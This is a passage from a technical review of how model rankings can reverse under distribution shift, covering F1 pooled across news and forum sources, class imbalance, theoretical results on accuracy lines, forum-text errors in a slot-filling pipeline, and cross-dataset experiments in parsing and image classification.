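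The consequences can be drastic. Suppose news and forums each supply 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are true:

| | News: returned / correct | News F1 | Forums: returned / correct | Forum F1 | Pooled F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80 / 64 | 0.71 | 300 / 52 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 100 / 70 | 0.70 | 20 / 15 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

A scores slightly better than B on both sources but far worse overall, because it returns so many forum answers that its low forum score gets 69% of the weight, compared with 38% for B. The binary CNN's 2015 results came close to this pattern, but across the two question steps rather than two sources.

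The F1 ranking can also reverse at more than one forum share. If only the forum share of the candidates varies, A leads below about 1.6% and above about 98.1%, and B leads in between. An evaluator who tested both models on pure news and then on pure forum text would pick A both times, even though B has the higher F1 on almost any mixture.

To forecast pooled F1 on a new mix, an evaluator should record three counts for each source: the answers the system returned, how many of those were correct, and how many true answers the source contains. These counts add across sources, so the evaluator can scale them to the new shares, sum them, and compute F1 from the totals. Averaging the per-source F1 scores instead can rank the systems in the wrong order.

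### When true answers become rarer

A second quantity that often changes with the corpus is the share of candidates that are true. Suppose a classifier accepts a fraction *t* of the true candidates and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and there are *k* wrong candidates for every true one. Then

F1 = 2*t*/(1 + *t* + *kf*).

A growing *k* hurts a classifier with a high *f* most. Compare a permissive classifier, which accepts 80% of true candidates and 10% of wrong ones, with a strict one, which accepts 60% and 4%:

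| True candidates | Permissive F1 | Strict F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| About 1 in 8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Both classifiers accept true and wrong candidates at the same rates as before, but their ranking reverses once fewer than about 12% of the candidates are true. If true candidates are rarer in a running pipeline than in the benchmark, that alone could favour stricter classifiers there, even if the style of the text is the same.

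*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that two classifiers can switch places on F1 when the label frequency changes. It shows the same for the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's results over all acceptance thresholds, so the problem isn't limited to badly chosen thresholds. However, if one classifier accepts a larger share of the true candidates and a smaller share of the wrong ones than the other, it has the higher F1 at any label frequency.

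Accuracy also depends on label frequency. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that accuracy is the average of the accuracies on true and on wrong candidates, weighted by how common each is. This is the mixture formula with labels in place of sources. The permissive and strict classifiers have equal accuracy when 23% of candidates are true. When between 12% and 23% are true, the permissive classifier has the higher F1 but the strict one has the higher accuracy.

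Macro F1 has the same problem, because each relation's F1 still depends on how many of its candidates are true. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, uses a "calibrated F1" that in effect replaces *k* with a chosen value, which makes scores comparable across test sets with different label frequencies. But in the table above, the choice of value still determines which classifier wins.

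The crossing point is also sensitive to errors in the measured rates. If the strict classifier accepts 5% of wrong candidates instead of 4%, the crossing point moves from 12% true candidates to 9%. If it accepts 3%, the crossing point moves to 15%. Brabec and colleagues therefore recommend building test sets that measure *t* and *f* precisely, even if their label frequency differs from the one in use, and then calculating precision for the frequency in use.

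This assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same when label frequency changes, which may be unrealistic. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) modelled a medical marker in populations where the causes of a disease were more or less common. The marker's accuracy on ill and on healthy people changed in every scenario, and could rise or fall. Something similar may have happened in 2015, when the question writers sought out ambiguous names. Such names would add wrong candidates, and probably more convincing ones, so *f* could rise along with *k*.

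A classifier's accuracy can differ between sources because their label frequencies differ. Liang and colleagues prove a formula for this difference. In simplified form, it multiplies the difference between the sources' shares of true examples by the difference between the classifier's accuracy on true examples and its accuracy on wrong ones. If the label frequencies were the 2015 acceptance rates for news and forum answers (29.7% and 23.5%), the permissive classifier would be 0.6 points more accurate on forums than on news, and the strict one 2.2 points more accurate. These effects are too small to produce the large drops of A and B on forums in the first example.

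The proof assumes that examples with the same label look alike in both groups. This rules out the shortcuts in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where a cat indoors looks different from a cat outdoors. So the formula explains an effect of label frequency, but not why models that rely on visible shortcuts fail on the minority.

### Changes inside a source

The crossing share is a forecast, and it holds only if each model's accuracy on each source stays the same. News from a different agency or year may be harder for one model than another. Writing *w*′ and *d*′ for the new shares and gaps, the change in A's lead has two parts:

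change in lead = sum of (*w*′ₛ − *w*ₛ)*d*ₛ + sum of *w*′ₛ(*d*′ₛ − *d*ₛ)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix with the old gaps held fixed, and the second is the effect of changes within the sources. For models A and B, suppose the mix stays at 95.3% news and 4.7% forum text, but A's accuracy on new news articles drops to 0.70 while B's stays at 0.74. A goes from 5.2 points ahead to 4.3 points behind, even though the first sum is zero because the shares are unchanged.

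Changes within a source can also cancel a reversal. Suppose forum text rises to 81.8%, which by itself would put A 7.1 points behind. But if A leads by 1 point on the new forum threads instead of trailing by 10, it ends up 1.9 points ahead overall.

How much of a change counts as "inside a source" depends on how finely the evaluator divides the corpus. If forum threads about football replace threads about companies, the forum share stays constant, so the change is inside the source unless each topic has its own category, which would make it a change of mix. With finer categories, a change of mix can explain more, but each category needs enough labelled examples to estimate the gap between the models.

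An evaluator without labels from the new corpus can't measure the score gaps between systems on it. Several theoretical results describe conditions under which the old ranking should hold or change.

### A case where the order carries over

Across many pairs of image datasets, models that do better on the old data also do better on the new. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple mathematical model of how this can happen.

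Each example is a list of *d* numbers with the label +1 or −1, and both labels are equally common. Examples labelled +1 scatter around a centre *μ* and the others around −*μ*, with the same spread *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by a list of weights *θ*, adds the products and predicts the sign of the total. If *θ* has length 1, the totals for the positive examples form a bell curve with centre *θ*·*μ* and spread *σ*. The accuracy is the share of this curve above zero, which depends only on *θ*·*μ*/*σ*, known as the probit of the accuracy. An accuracy of 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 93.3% has a probit of 1.5.

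On the new data, the centre moves to *αμ* + *β*Δ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes *γσ*. The numbers *α*, *β* and *γ* are positive. Substituting these gives

new probit = (*α*/*γ*) × old probit + (*β*/*γσ*) × *θ*·Δ.

The first term multiplies every model's probit by the same positive factor, so it raises or lowers scores without changing their order. Only the second term can change the ranking. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed *θ*, so *θ*·Δ is close to zero. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the second term is no larger than (*β*/*γσ*)√(2 ln(2/*δ*)/*d*).

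The number of dimensions matters a great deal. Suppose *α* = 0.7, *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1, as in their simulation, and *σ* = 1. With 100,000 dimensions, a model with 80% accuracy on the old data stays ahead of a rival at 79.6% with probability at least 90%. With 100 dimensions, the same guarantee holds only for rivals below about 67%. This benefit from more dimensions relies on the total size *β* of the random movement staying fixed as dimensions are added. If each of the *d* numbers moves by its own fixed amount, *β* grows with √*d* and extra dimensions no longer help.

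A change of mix can reverse the order of models A and B because the model that is more accurate on news is less accurate on forums. If accuracy on forums rose with accuracy on news for every model, the same model would be better on both, and no change of mix could reverse the order.

Miller and colleagues describe three ways in which a model's score on the old data can fail to predict its score on the new data. An adversary who knows the models can choose the shift between the two datasets, Δ, to hurt particular models. A model may have learned about Δ from extra training data, such as forum posts for a language model, and so do better on the new data than its old score suggests. Or the data may vary more in some directions than in others.

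Two features are enough to show the last case. Suppose feature 1 has its centres at ±1 and a spread of 1, while feature 2 has its centres at ±0.15 and a spread of 0.1. A classifier that uses only feature 2 is 93% accurate, and one that uses only feature 1 is 84% accurate. Adding random noise with a spread of 1 to both features lowers accuracy to 56% with feature 2 and 76% with feature 1. Feature 2 was a faint but very regular cue, like the punctuation of edited news, so noise that only weakens feature 1 makes feature 2 almost useless.

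Miller and colleagues tested this idea by adding noise to photographs. When the noise varied in the same pattern as the images, a straight line accounted for 93% of the variation in the models' new scores (on the probit scale), compared with 44% when the noise was equal in every direction. They acknowledge that the theory is far simpler than real data and doesn't fully explain which real changes preserve the line. The theory also covers only accuracy with balanced labels, so it doesn't cover a relation classifier that is scored by F1 and whose candidates are mostly wrong.

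### Label noise can turn the ranking upside down

Miller and colleagues model new data that differ from the old in a direction unrelated to the classifiers. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study a change that runs against the classifiers' weights, and find that classifiers that are more accurate on the old data can then be less accurate on the new data.

They divide the features into signal features, which fully determine the correct label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The new data differ only in the nuisance features. In slot filling, the words that state a relation would be signal, and spelling or layout might be nuisance. This kind of change can happen within a source, even if each source's share of the data stays the same.

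Their theorem gives three conditions under which a linear classifier fails on the new data:

- It gives real weight to nuisance features. Every such weight that isn't zero has a size between *τ* and *M*.
- The change pushes against these weights on average, by an amount *γ* per unit of weight. (This *γ* has nothing to do with the one above.)
- Its totals on the old data are not too far from zero. With *m* nuisance features in use, the largest positive total *C* is at most *τγm*.

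The change then lowers the total by at least *τγm* on average, enough to flip a positive decision. If the features move independently with a random spread of at most about *σ*, the chance of a flip is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = *m*(*τγ* − *C*/*m*)²/(2*σ*²*M*²). For example, with *τ* = 0.1, *M* = 0.2, *γ* = 0.5, *C* = 2 and *σ* = 1, a classifier that uses 100 nuisance features gets at least 68% of these decisions wrong, and one that uses 200 gets at least 98% wrong.

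Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, leads a classifier to use so many nuisance features. The signal features point to the correct label, so a classifier that fits every training label must memorise the wrong ones through accidental patterns in the nuisance features. A larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise, but it also gives a better estimate of the signal. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised accuracy on the old data and lowered it on the new data. Ranking those classifiers by accuracy on the old data would put the ones that do worst on the new data first.

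Memorisation is an important part of the explanation. In an experiment on satellite images, accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data were negatively correlated among models that fitted all the noisy labels. Among models that didn't, for instance because training stopped early, the correlation stayed positive but was weaker than with clean labels. Shortcuts without label noise weren't enough to make the correlation negative.

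The theorem bounds the errors of one classifier and doesn't directly compare two. The ranking reverses only if the classifiers with better accuracy on the old corpus also rely more on nuisance features, which Sanyal and colleagues show mainly by simulation. In the simulations, the negative correlation was strongest when the change ran directly against the weights, and it weakened as the change became closer to perpendicular to them. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exactly perpendicular change is very unlikely in practice, but their theorem requires a change against the weights that is large enough to outweigh the classifier's totals. Applying this account to slot filling would require knowing how many training labels were wrong, whether the classifiers memorised them, and the direction of the change to forum text.

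### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, replace sources with levels of difficulty. They place each test item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and describe a model by its expected score at each level. The model's benchmark score is the average of these expected scores over the benchmark's items. If model A is better on easy items and model B is better on hard ones, A ranks first on a benchmark of mostly easy items, but B ranks first on a target with mostly hard items.

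Their mismatch measure, DDM, is the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the scale to match the target distribution. Let *L* be the fastest rate at which A's lead over B changes along the scale. Then A's leads on the benchmark and the target differ by at most *L* × DDM, so a benchmark lead larger than this can't reverse on the target. For a benchmark with *n* items and *k* independent runs per item, random variation in the answers adds at most √(2 ln(2/*δ*)/(*nk*)) to this difference, with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

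The maths benchmark MATH-500 has a DDM of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty. If A's lead changes steadily by 20 points from the easiest item to the hardest, *L* is 0.2 and the mismatch can shift the lead by at most 3.3 points. With eight runs on each of the 500 problems, sampling error can shift it by up to another 4.3 points at 95% confidence, so only a measured lead above 7.6 points is sure to keep its sign at that confidence level. In practice, *L* is hard to know. Finding it would require measuring both models at every level of difficulty, and those measurements could be used to calculate the lead on the target directly.

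Sun and colleagues use an even spread of difficulty as the default target when nothing is known about where the models differ. Ten of their 25 benchmarks have a DDM of at least 0.10 from that target. They also removed items from eight maths benchmarks to make the spread more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the average ranking on the other seven. The mean Spearman's ρ rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random raised it only to 0.895. Much of the gain came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The mean for the other seven benchmarks rose from 0.932 to 0.950. This is modest evidence that difficulty affects rankings, and it comes only from comparisons among maths benchmarks.

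The statistical model used to estimate difficulty rules out the reversals that the theory allows. It gives each language model one ability and each item one difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. The abler language model therefore has a better chance on every item, so no mix of difficulties could reverse the order. In real results, the language model with the better overall score did worse on individual items in 4% to 26% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark, though some of these will be chance. Giving each language model several abilities would allow true reversals, but most of those fits didn't produce stable estimates.

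A single difficulty scale also can't distinguish sources that are equally hard for different reasons. Models A and B score 0.50 and 0.60 on forums. Suppose they score 0.60 and 0.50 on legal documents, because A handles long sentences better and B handles odd spelling better. Average accuracy is 0.55 on both sources, so the scale would show no mismatch between a benchmark of legal documents and a forum corpus. Yet the benchmark would rank A first, even though B is ten points better on the forums.

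## What forum text does to each stage of a pipeline

In a pipeline, a relation classifier receives sentences and names that earlier programs have extracted from the raw text. Those programs make more mistakes on text unlike the text they were developed on, so moving from news to forums can change the classifier's input even if people state the relation in the same words.

### One forum reply, stage by stage

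Petrov and McDonald's *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* describes a contest in which programs trained on Wall Street Journal articles analysed the grammar of web text. Web writers use punctuation and capitals inconsistently, misspell words and use slang. They also write more questions, commands, lists of names and sentence fragments than journalists do. In newsgroup posts, 23.1% of the words did not occur in the Journal training articles, compared with 27.7% in posts from the question site Yahoo! Answers and 11.5% in other Journal articles.

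Forum threads add quoted replies, nicknames, and pronouns that refer to someone named several posts earlier. Suppose one user writes "Steve Jobs started Apple on his own." Another user quotes this and replies on three lines, without capitals or full stops: "no way", "woz started it with him", "he built the first one himself". For the query "Who founded Apple?", the second line gives a correct answer, Steve Wozniak. Each stage can lose or damage it:

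- Sentence splitting: a splitter that relies on full stops turns the three lines into one long sentence.
- Name recognition: the program has to tag "woz" as a person without the help of a capital letter. If it fails, Wozniak never becomes a candidate.
- Coreference resolution: "it" means Apple, but the name is in the other user's post. If the program doesn't make the link, the system finds no mention of Apple in the line and drops it.
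- Relation classification: at best, the classifier receives "woz started it with him", with placeholders for the company and the candidate. At worst, it receives a merged sentence or nothing.

Pink and colleagues measured such losses on the 2011 competition data, for all sources together. When every noun phrase counted as a candidate, the candidates covered 97% of the correct answers. Limiting them to names tagged by a recogniser reduced this to 90%, mostly because the recogniser missed a name or tagged only part of it. Also requiring the answer to share a sentence with a mention of the queried entity reduced coverage to 80% with automatic coreference and 64% without it. Simple rules that match names by their first word, last word or initials raised the 64% to 76%. These rules ignore capitals, which would help on forums, but they would not link "woz" to "Steve Wozniak" because it matches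 neither word.

### Forum-specific steps in the 2015 system

The slot-filling team at LMU Munich's Center for Information and Language Processing (CIS) expected some of these problems. Adel and Schütze (2015), in *CIS at TAC Cold Start 2015*, list the steps their system applied only to forum documents. It skipped text that the forum software marked as a quotation, normalised odd capitals (turning "sErVice" into "service"), and ran the sentence splitter with a different setting. They do not name the setting, but it may well have treated a line break as the end of a sentence.

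In the 2019 article, Adel and Schütze call genre-specific processing crucial for reducing noise in the later stages. They give no scores for the system without it, so its effect on the final results is unknown. Each step also has a likely drawback. Skipping quotations stops the system from processing the same sentence again in every reply that quotes it, but in the example it also removes the nearest mention of Apple, which "it" refers to. Normalising capitals helps with "sErVice", but a rule that lowercased everything would remove the capital that distinguishes Apple from an apple.

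Other parts of the system suited news better. Before the evaluation, Adel and Schütze found that their coreference program often failed to link phrases such as "the 30-year-old" to a person, so they added a rule for sentences that begin with such a phrase. If the previous sentence mentions the queried entity and no other entity follows the phrase, the system treats the phrase as referring to the queried entity. Journalists often replace names with such phrases and forum users probably do so less, so the rule likely recovered more answers from news. The system also searched for common nicknames, but only for the person in the query. That would help with a question about Wozniak, but not with finding "woz" as an answer.

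Forum documents can also contain a good deal of news. Ellis and colleagues report that annotators for another 2015 task, on events, avoided threads with more than a small amount of quoted newswire because they wanted informal text. Ellis and colleagues mention no such rule for slot filling. Some of the forum text in the 2015 corpus may therefore be pasted news articles, which the system would have skipped only where users had marked them as quotations.

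### What reaches the classifier

The classifier sees only the candidates these stages pass on, so their settings affect what share of its input is correct. In Pink and colleagues' data, the system with coreference kept 80% of 535 correct answers among 49,170 candidates, or about one correct answer per 115 candidates. Without coreference, it kept 64% among 18,331 candidates, or about one per 54. Adding coreference therefore roughly halved the share of correct candidates, which by itself favours a stricter classifier. Both shares are far below the benchmark's one in five.

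Splitting errors also add wrong candidates. Suppose each of three lines in a post names two people, and only the first line mentions Apple. With correct splitting, Apple has two candidate founders. If the splitter merges the lines, Apple has six, and the four extra ones are probably wrong.

A sentence-splitting error can affect two classifiers in opposite ways. If it adds words between the two names, the phrase matcher will often reject the candidate. The CNN keeps the three strongest signals that each of its filters finds before, between and after the names, regardless of their position within those stretches, so the word "started" from a neighbouring line could lead it to accept a wrong candidate. The same error may therefore lower the phrase matcher's recall and the CNN's precision, and a benchmark of well-split sentences would not reveal either effect.

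Every benchmark sentence had to contain both the entity and the answer, so the benchmark probably also under-represents sentences that refer to the entity only as "he" and reach the classifier only through coreference. When Adel and Schütze switched off coreference in the 2015 pipeline, the jointly trained system's correct answers fell from 398 to 366 and its pooled F1 fell from 22.17 to 20.85. If forum users refer to entities named in other posts more often than journalists refer to entities named in other sentences, the classifier's input from forums will differ from the benchmark even more.

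### Where the 2015 system lost answers

The 2019 article measures how many of the correct answers to first-step questions remain after each stage of the pipeline. Document retrieval lost the most, about 21 points, finding documents that contained 78.82% of the answers. Keeping only the 100 most relevant documents removed almost 5 more points, and selecting sentences that mention the queried entity removed another 6.95. Only 59.64% of the correct answers reached the classifier, so entity linking and name extraction must account for most of the remaining loss of about 7 points.

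Adel and Schütze also inspected 120 wrong answers from the official 2015 runs to find which stage caused each. They attributed 61% to classification and 21% to candidate extraction (16% to name recognition, 4% to sentence splitting and 1% to coreference). Alternative names caused 9%, as when the system took "NL" to mean Nest Labs instead of the National League, and entity linking caused 2%. They could not assign the remaining 7% to a single stage. The analysis covers only answers that the system returned, so if a name recogniser misses "woz" and no answer results, the failure appears only in the recall figures.

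Neither analysis separates news from forums, so these figures do not show that forum text caused the losses. Some of the examples suggest other causes. Adel and Schütze consider long sentences with several relations the classifier's most important difficulty. Their example is a sentence about the death of the rifle designer Mikhail Kalashnikov, which ends with "local media reported" and reads like a news agency story. The classifier took Moscow as the place of death, although the sentence mentions the city only to say how far away he died.

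The recall of 59.64% isn't unusually low, either. The 2015 system description gives a recall of 55% to 62% at the same point in the pipeline on the 2013 and 2014 data. The comparison is rough, because the team changed the system in between and the 2015 collection was far smaller, which may have made retrieval easier. Both figures also leave out correct answers that no system or annotator found, so a "woz" that everyone missed would not count as lost. Still, nothing here suggests that the new corpus caused a collapse in the early stages.

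Ellis and colleagues give the only published split by source, which combines all competing systems. Forum answers were somewhat less reliable than news answers, but the percentages don't show which stage was responsible. The difference could also be due to different questions, since some facts appear in only one kind of source.

### Thresholds, weights and cut-offs from earlier years

A setting chosen on older labelled data can reverse a ranking even if the better classifier is still better on the new text. Suppose that news and forums each contain 100 true answers, and that the developers set each model's acceptance threshold on news:

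| | News, old threshold (right / wrong) | Forums, old threshold (right / wrong) | Forums, best threshold (right / wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 75 / 25, F1 0.75 | 40 / 10, F1 0.53 | 70 / 30, F1 0.70 |
| Model B | 68 / 30, F1 0.69 | 60 / 30, F1 0.63 | 65 / 38, F1 0.64 |

Model A gives lower scores to unfamiliar wording, so many true answers from forums fall just below its threshold. It still tends to score true answers above wrong ones, and a lower threshold would make it rank first again. An evaluator who saw only the results at the old threshold would conclude that model B handles forums better.

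The weights that combine several classifiers can have a similar effect. Suppose an SVM gives a forum sentence a score of 0.2, a CNN gives it 0.8, and the system accepts anything above 0.5. If the SVM did better on the old data and has a weight of 0.7, the combined score is 0.38 and the system rejects the sentence. With the weights swapped, the score is 0.62 and the system accepts it. In the 2016 study, Adel and colleagues chose such weights using examples from 2012 and 2013, which came mostly from news. The CNN's weight was zero for ten of the 24 relations, so for those ten, even a CNN that did much better on forum text could not have changed the combined output.

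Adel and Schütze also chose the limit of 100 documents using the 2013 and 2014 data, where they judged it a good compromise between recall and running time. The limit applied to every classifier, so it could change their ranking only if the discarded documents suited one classifier better than another, for instance because more of them were forum threads. The team had also used earlier data to limit the number of answers for relations that allow several. A low limit on answers hides the difference between a classifier that finds many correct answers and one that finds only the easiest.

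A choice based on old data can go wrong even when the genre stays the same. On the 2013 and 2014 data, Adel and Schütze found that entity linking lost correct answers by picking the wrong entity. In the 2015 competition, however, the same system had a pooled F1 of 20.13 with entity linking and 19.66 without it. They suspect that the 2015 queries contained more ambiguous names, which would fit the consortium's new rules for writing queries.

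### Two classifiers on news and web text

In the 2016 study, Adel and colleagues directly tested whether genre changes the order of classifiers. They trained SVMs and CNNs on news alone and on web text alone, then tested every model on both genres. They cut the news set to the size of the web set so that the amount of training data could not explain any difference. Their counts put web pages and forums into one category, so the experiment doesn't isolate forum text. The classifiers ran on benchmark sentences, so the test excludes the rest of the pipeline.

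These are the F1 scores (SVM / CNN) of the models trained on news, for the six relations that the study reports:

| Relation | News, development | Web, development | News, test | Web, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's children | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Person's age | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.33 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.83 |
| Person's spouse | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
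| Organization's other names | 0.22 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.67 | 0.19 / 0.37 |
| Organization's headquarters | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Organization's parent | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.08 / 0.07 |

The clearest reversal is for the relation between a person and their children. On the development data, the SVM leads the CNN by 7 points on news but trails it by 11 on web text. On the web test data, the two tie. For the relation between an organization and its parent, the order changes between news and web text in both sets, but in opposite directions and by one or two points. No relation reverses the same way in both sets. Averaged over the six relations, the CNN leads on news and web text in both sets.

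Changing the training text had a more repeatable effect. In finding an organization's other names, the news-trained CNN beat the news-trained SVM on web text, 0.51 to 0.27 on the development data and 0.37 to 0.19 on the test data. When both were trained on web text instead, the SVM won on the same sentences, 0.60 to 0.56 on the development data and 0.49 to 0.38 on the test data. A benchmark result for the SVM or the CNN may therefore not hold after developers retrain the models on text closer to the deployment corpus.

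The scores on web text are also unstable. The news-trained SVM has an F1 of 0.33 for ages on the web development data and 0.73 on the web test data. Adel and colleagues remark that the two sets of web results do not seem closely related and suspect that web text is noisier and harder to predict. The classifiers' ranking on older web examples would therefore have been a poor predictor of their ranking on other web examples, even from the same competitions.

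### Parsers and discourse classifiers outside the news

The 2012 contest compared many more systems, all of them parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Pipelines often run a parser before extracting relations. Eleven teams trained parsers on 30,060 Journal sentences, with help from unlabelled web text, and Petrov and McDonald tested them on Yahoo! Answers, newsgroups, customer reviews and further Journal articles. In the track for dependency parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on, the best system on web text ranked seventh on the Journal. Scores on the three kinds of web text correlated well with each other but much less with scores on the Journal. Still, systems that parsed news better generally parsed web text better too, with only a few clear exceptions.

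The ranking of parsers on web text depended partly on an earlier stage of the pipeline. Many parsers first label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the accuracy of these labels fell to about 90% on web text. Systems with better labels also parsed better, and many teams reported significant gains when they supplied the correct labels. A parser could therefore move up the web ranking because its labelling program was more accurate on web text.

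The scoring procedure also favoured teams whose parsers produced sentence trees. The organizers created the reference answers for dependency parsing by running hand-annotated trees through an automatic converter, which made more mistakes on web text than on news, for example on lists without an "and". They ran the tree parsers' output through the same converter, so it could contain the same mistakes and receive credit for them. Parsers that produced word links directly had learned from news, where the converter rarely failed, so they had no way to reproduce those mistakes.

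A more recent paper, *GDTB* (Liu, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024), separates the difficulty of the text from the effect of training on news. It tested a neural classifier that decides how two passages are connected, for instance as cause and effect. When trained on the Wall Street Journal, the classifier was 75.7% accurate on other Journal articles and 56.6% accurate on a corpus of 16 genres that includes Reddit threads. Training on the mixed corpus raised accuracy on that corpus to 64.5%, even though it supplied much less training data. At least 7.9 of the 19.1 lost points therefore came from training on a different kind of text. The paper tested only one classifier, so the drop doesn't show whether the ranking of models would change.

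The Journal-trained classifier was particularly weak on questions, one of the features that Petrov and McDonald had singled out. Question-answer pairs make up 3.4% of the annotated relations in the mixed corpus and 0.3% in the Journal. On these pairs in the mixed corpus, the Journal-trained classifier was right 59% of the time, and the one trained on mixed text was right 88% of the time.

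## Experiments that test the same models on several datasets

The experiments on news and web text compared either two kinds of classifier or the parsers of eleven teams. Image classification studies have compared up to a thousand models on the same pair of datasets. In some of these studies the models ranked in nearly the same order on both datasets, while in others the ranking on the first dataset barely predicted the ranking on the second. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies differed in how far apart the models were in quality and whether the researchers retrained them on the new data.

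### Rebuilding a test set from the same source

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image classifiers for years. CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection with ten kinds of object. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes building a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr, the original source, for pictures from just after the original collection ended. They asked crowd workers which pictures showed the right object, and chose 10,000 that workers had selected about as often as the original images. They then ran 67 models on the new ImageNet images and 34 on the new CIFAR-10 images, without retraining any of them.

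Every model lost accuracy, and all but the two weakest ImageNet models lost between 10 and 14 points. The rankings hardly changed, though. Spearman's ρ, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.997 for ImageNet and 0.98 for a version of the new CIFAR-10 set with the same number of images per class. Of the 67 ImageNet models, 32 kept their exact rank and none moved by more than five places.

The exception is the top four models, which scored between 82.5% and 82.9% on the old images and either 72.1% or 72.2% on the new ones. Among these four, ρ is −0.8, and the old winner came third. On another version of the new test set, built from the same pool but with images that workers had selected more often, yet another of the four came first. These reversals are hardly a failure of the benchmark, since the four models are two architectures in two software versions each and the new scores have a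 margin of error of about 0.9 points. A developer who picked the old winner would have lost at most 0.1 points.

Recht and colleagues tested whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores of recent models. If it had, recent models should have lost more accuracy than older models when tested on new images, but the better models lost less. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Tuning could still have inflated every model's original score by the same amount, but that would not change their ranking.

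Their results also show clearly that scores can change while rankings mostly hold. The three versions of the new ImageNet test differ only in how often workers had selected the images. The models' average accuracy was 12 points below the old figure on one version and 2 points above it on another, yet a straight line fitted the old and new scores well on all three. However, rebuilding a test set is one of the mildest ways to change the data, and moving from newspapers to forums is a much larger change.

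### Larger changes with the weights held fixed

The theory by Miller and colleagues described earlier was an attempt to explain their own experiments, which covered more than 3,000 trained models and several larger changes of data. They measured agreement on the probit scale by *R*², the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, which is the square of Pearson's *r*. Some of their results:

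| Old data and new data | Models | *R*² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 and another rebuilt version of it | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 and photos of the same objects from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images and later ones, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras and cameras elsewhere, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras and cameras elsewhere, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

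The satellite and wildlife data come from practical uses, so stable rankings are not limited to careful copies of a benchmark. But an *R*² of 0.536 corresponds to an *r* of only 0.73, so many models could still change order. The high values are also partly due to the choice of models, which range from nearest-neighbour methods to large modern networks and include models trained on small and large amounts of data. Almost any test would put the ends of that range in the right order.

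The last two rows are separate because wildlife models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife images. With two lines, rankings can reverse even if each line is perfectly straight. Suppose every pretrained model loses 5 points at new camera locations and every other model loses 15. A model trained from scratch that scored 80% would fall to 65%, while a pretrained one would fall from 75% to 70% and overtake it. On the satellite images, however, pretrained models stayed on the same line as the rest.

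In one medical dataset, there was no linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and on new data. The task was to find tumours in microscope images of tissue, and the new images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and stained its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. A benchmark from the training hospitals therefore could not have shown which of these models would do best at the new one. Neither averaging each model's results over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced it.

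### One source ranking and two outside datasets

A ranking can also hold on one outside dataset and fail on another. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) studied classifiers for images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera. They trained 11 backbones, which are networks pretrained on general images, on Kvasir-Capsule, a dataset from one Norwegian hospital. They then tested the models, without further training, on images from a hospital in Delhi (the CV2024 test set) and from two German clinics (Galar). All rankings use macro F1 over the eight classes that the three datasets share.

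The Kvasir ranking agreed with the Galar ranking at ρ = 0.70 but with the CV2024 ranking at only 0.19. The two outside datasets agreed with each other at 0.26. Three backbones illustrate the changes:

| Backbone | Rank on Kvasir | Rank on CV2024 | Rank on Galar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B/384 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The results on Galar supported choosing the Kvasir winner, but that model ranked fifth on the Delhi data. Kvasir and Galar may agree because Galar includes images from the same model of capsule as Kvasir, but Hanson and Jha did not test this.

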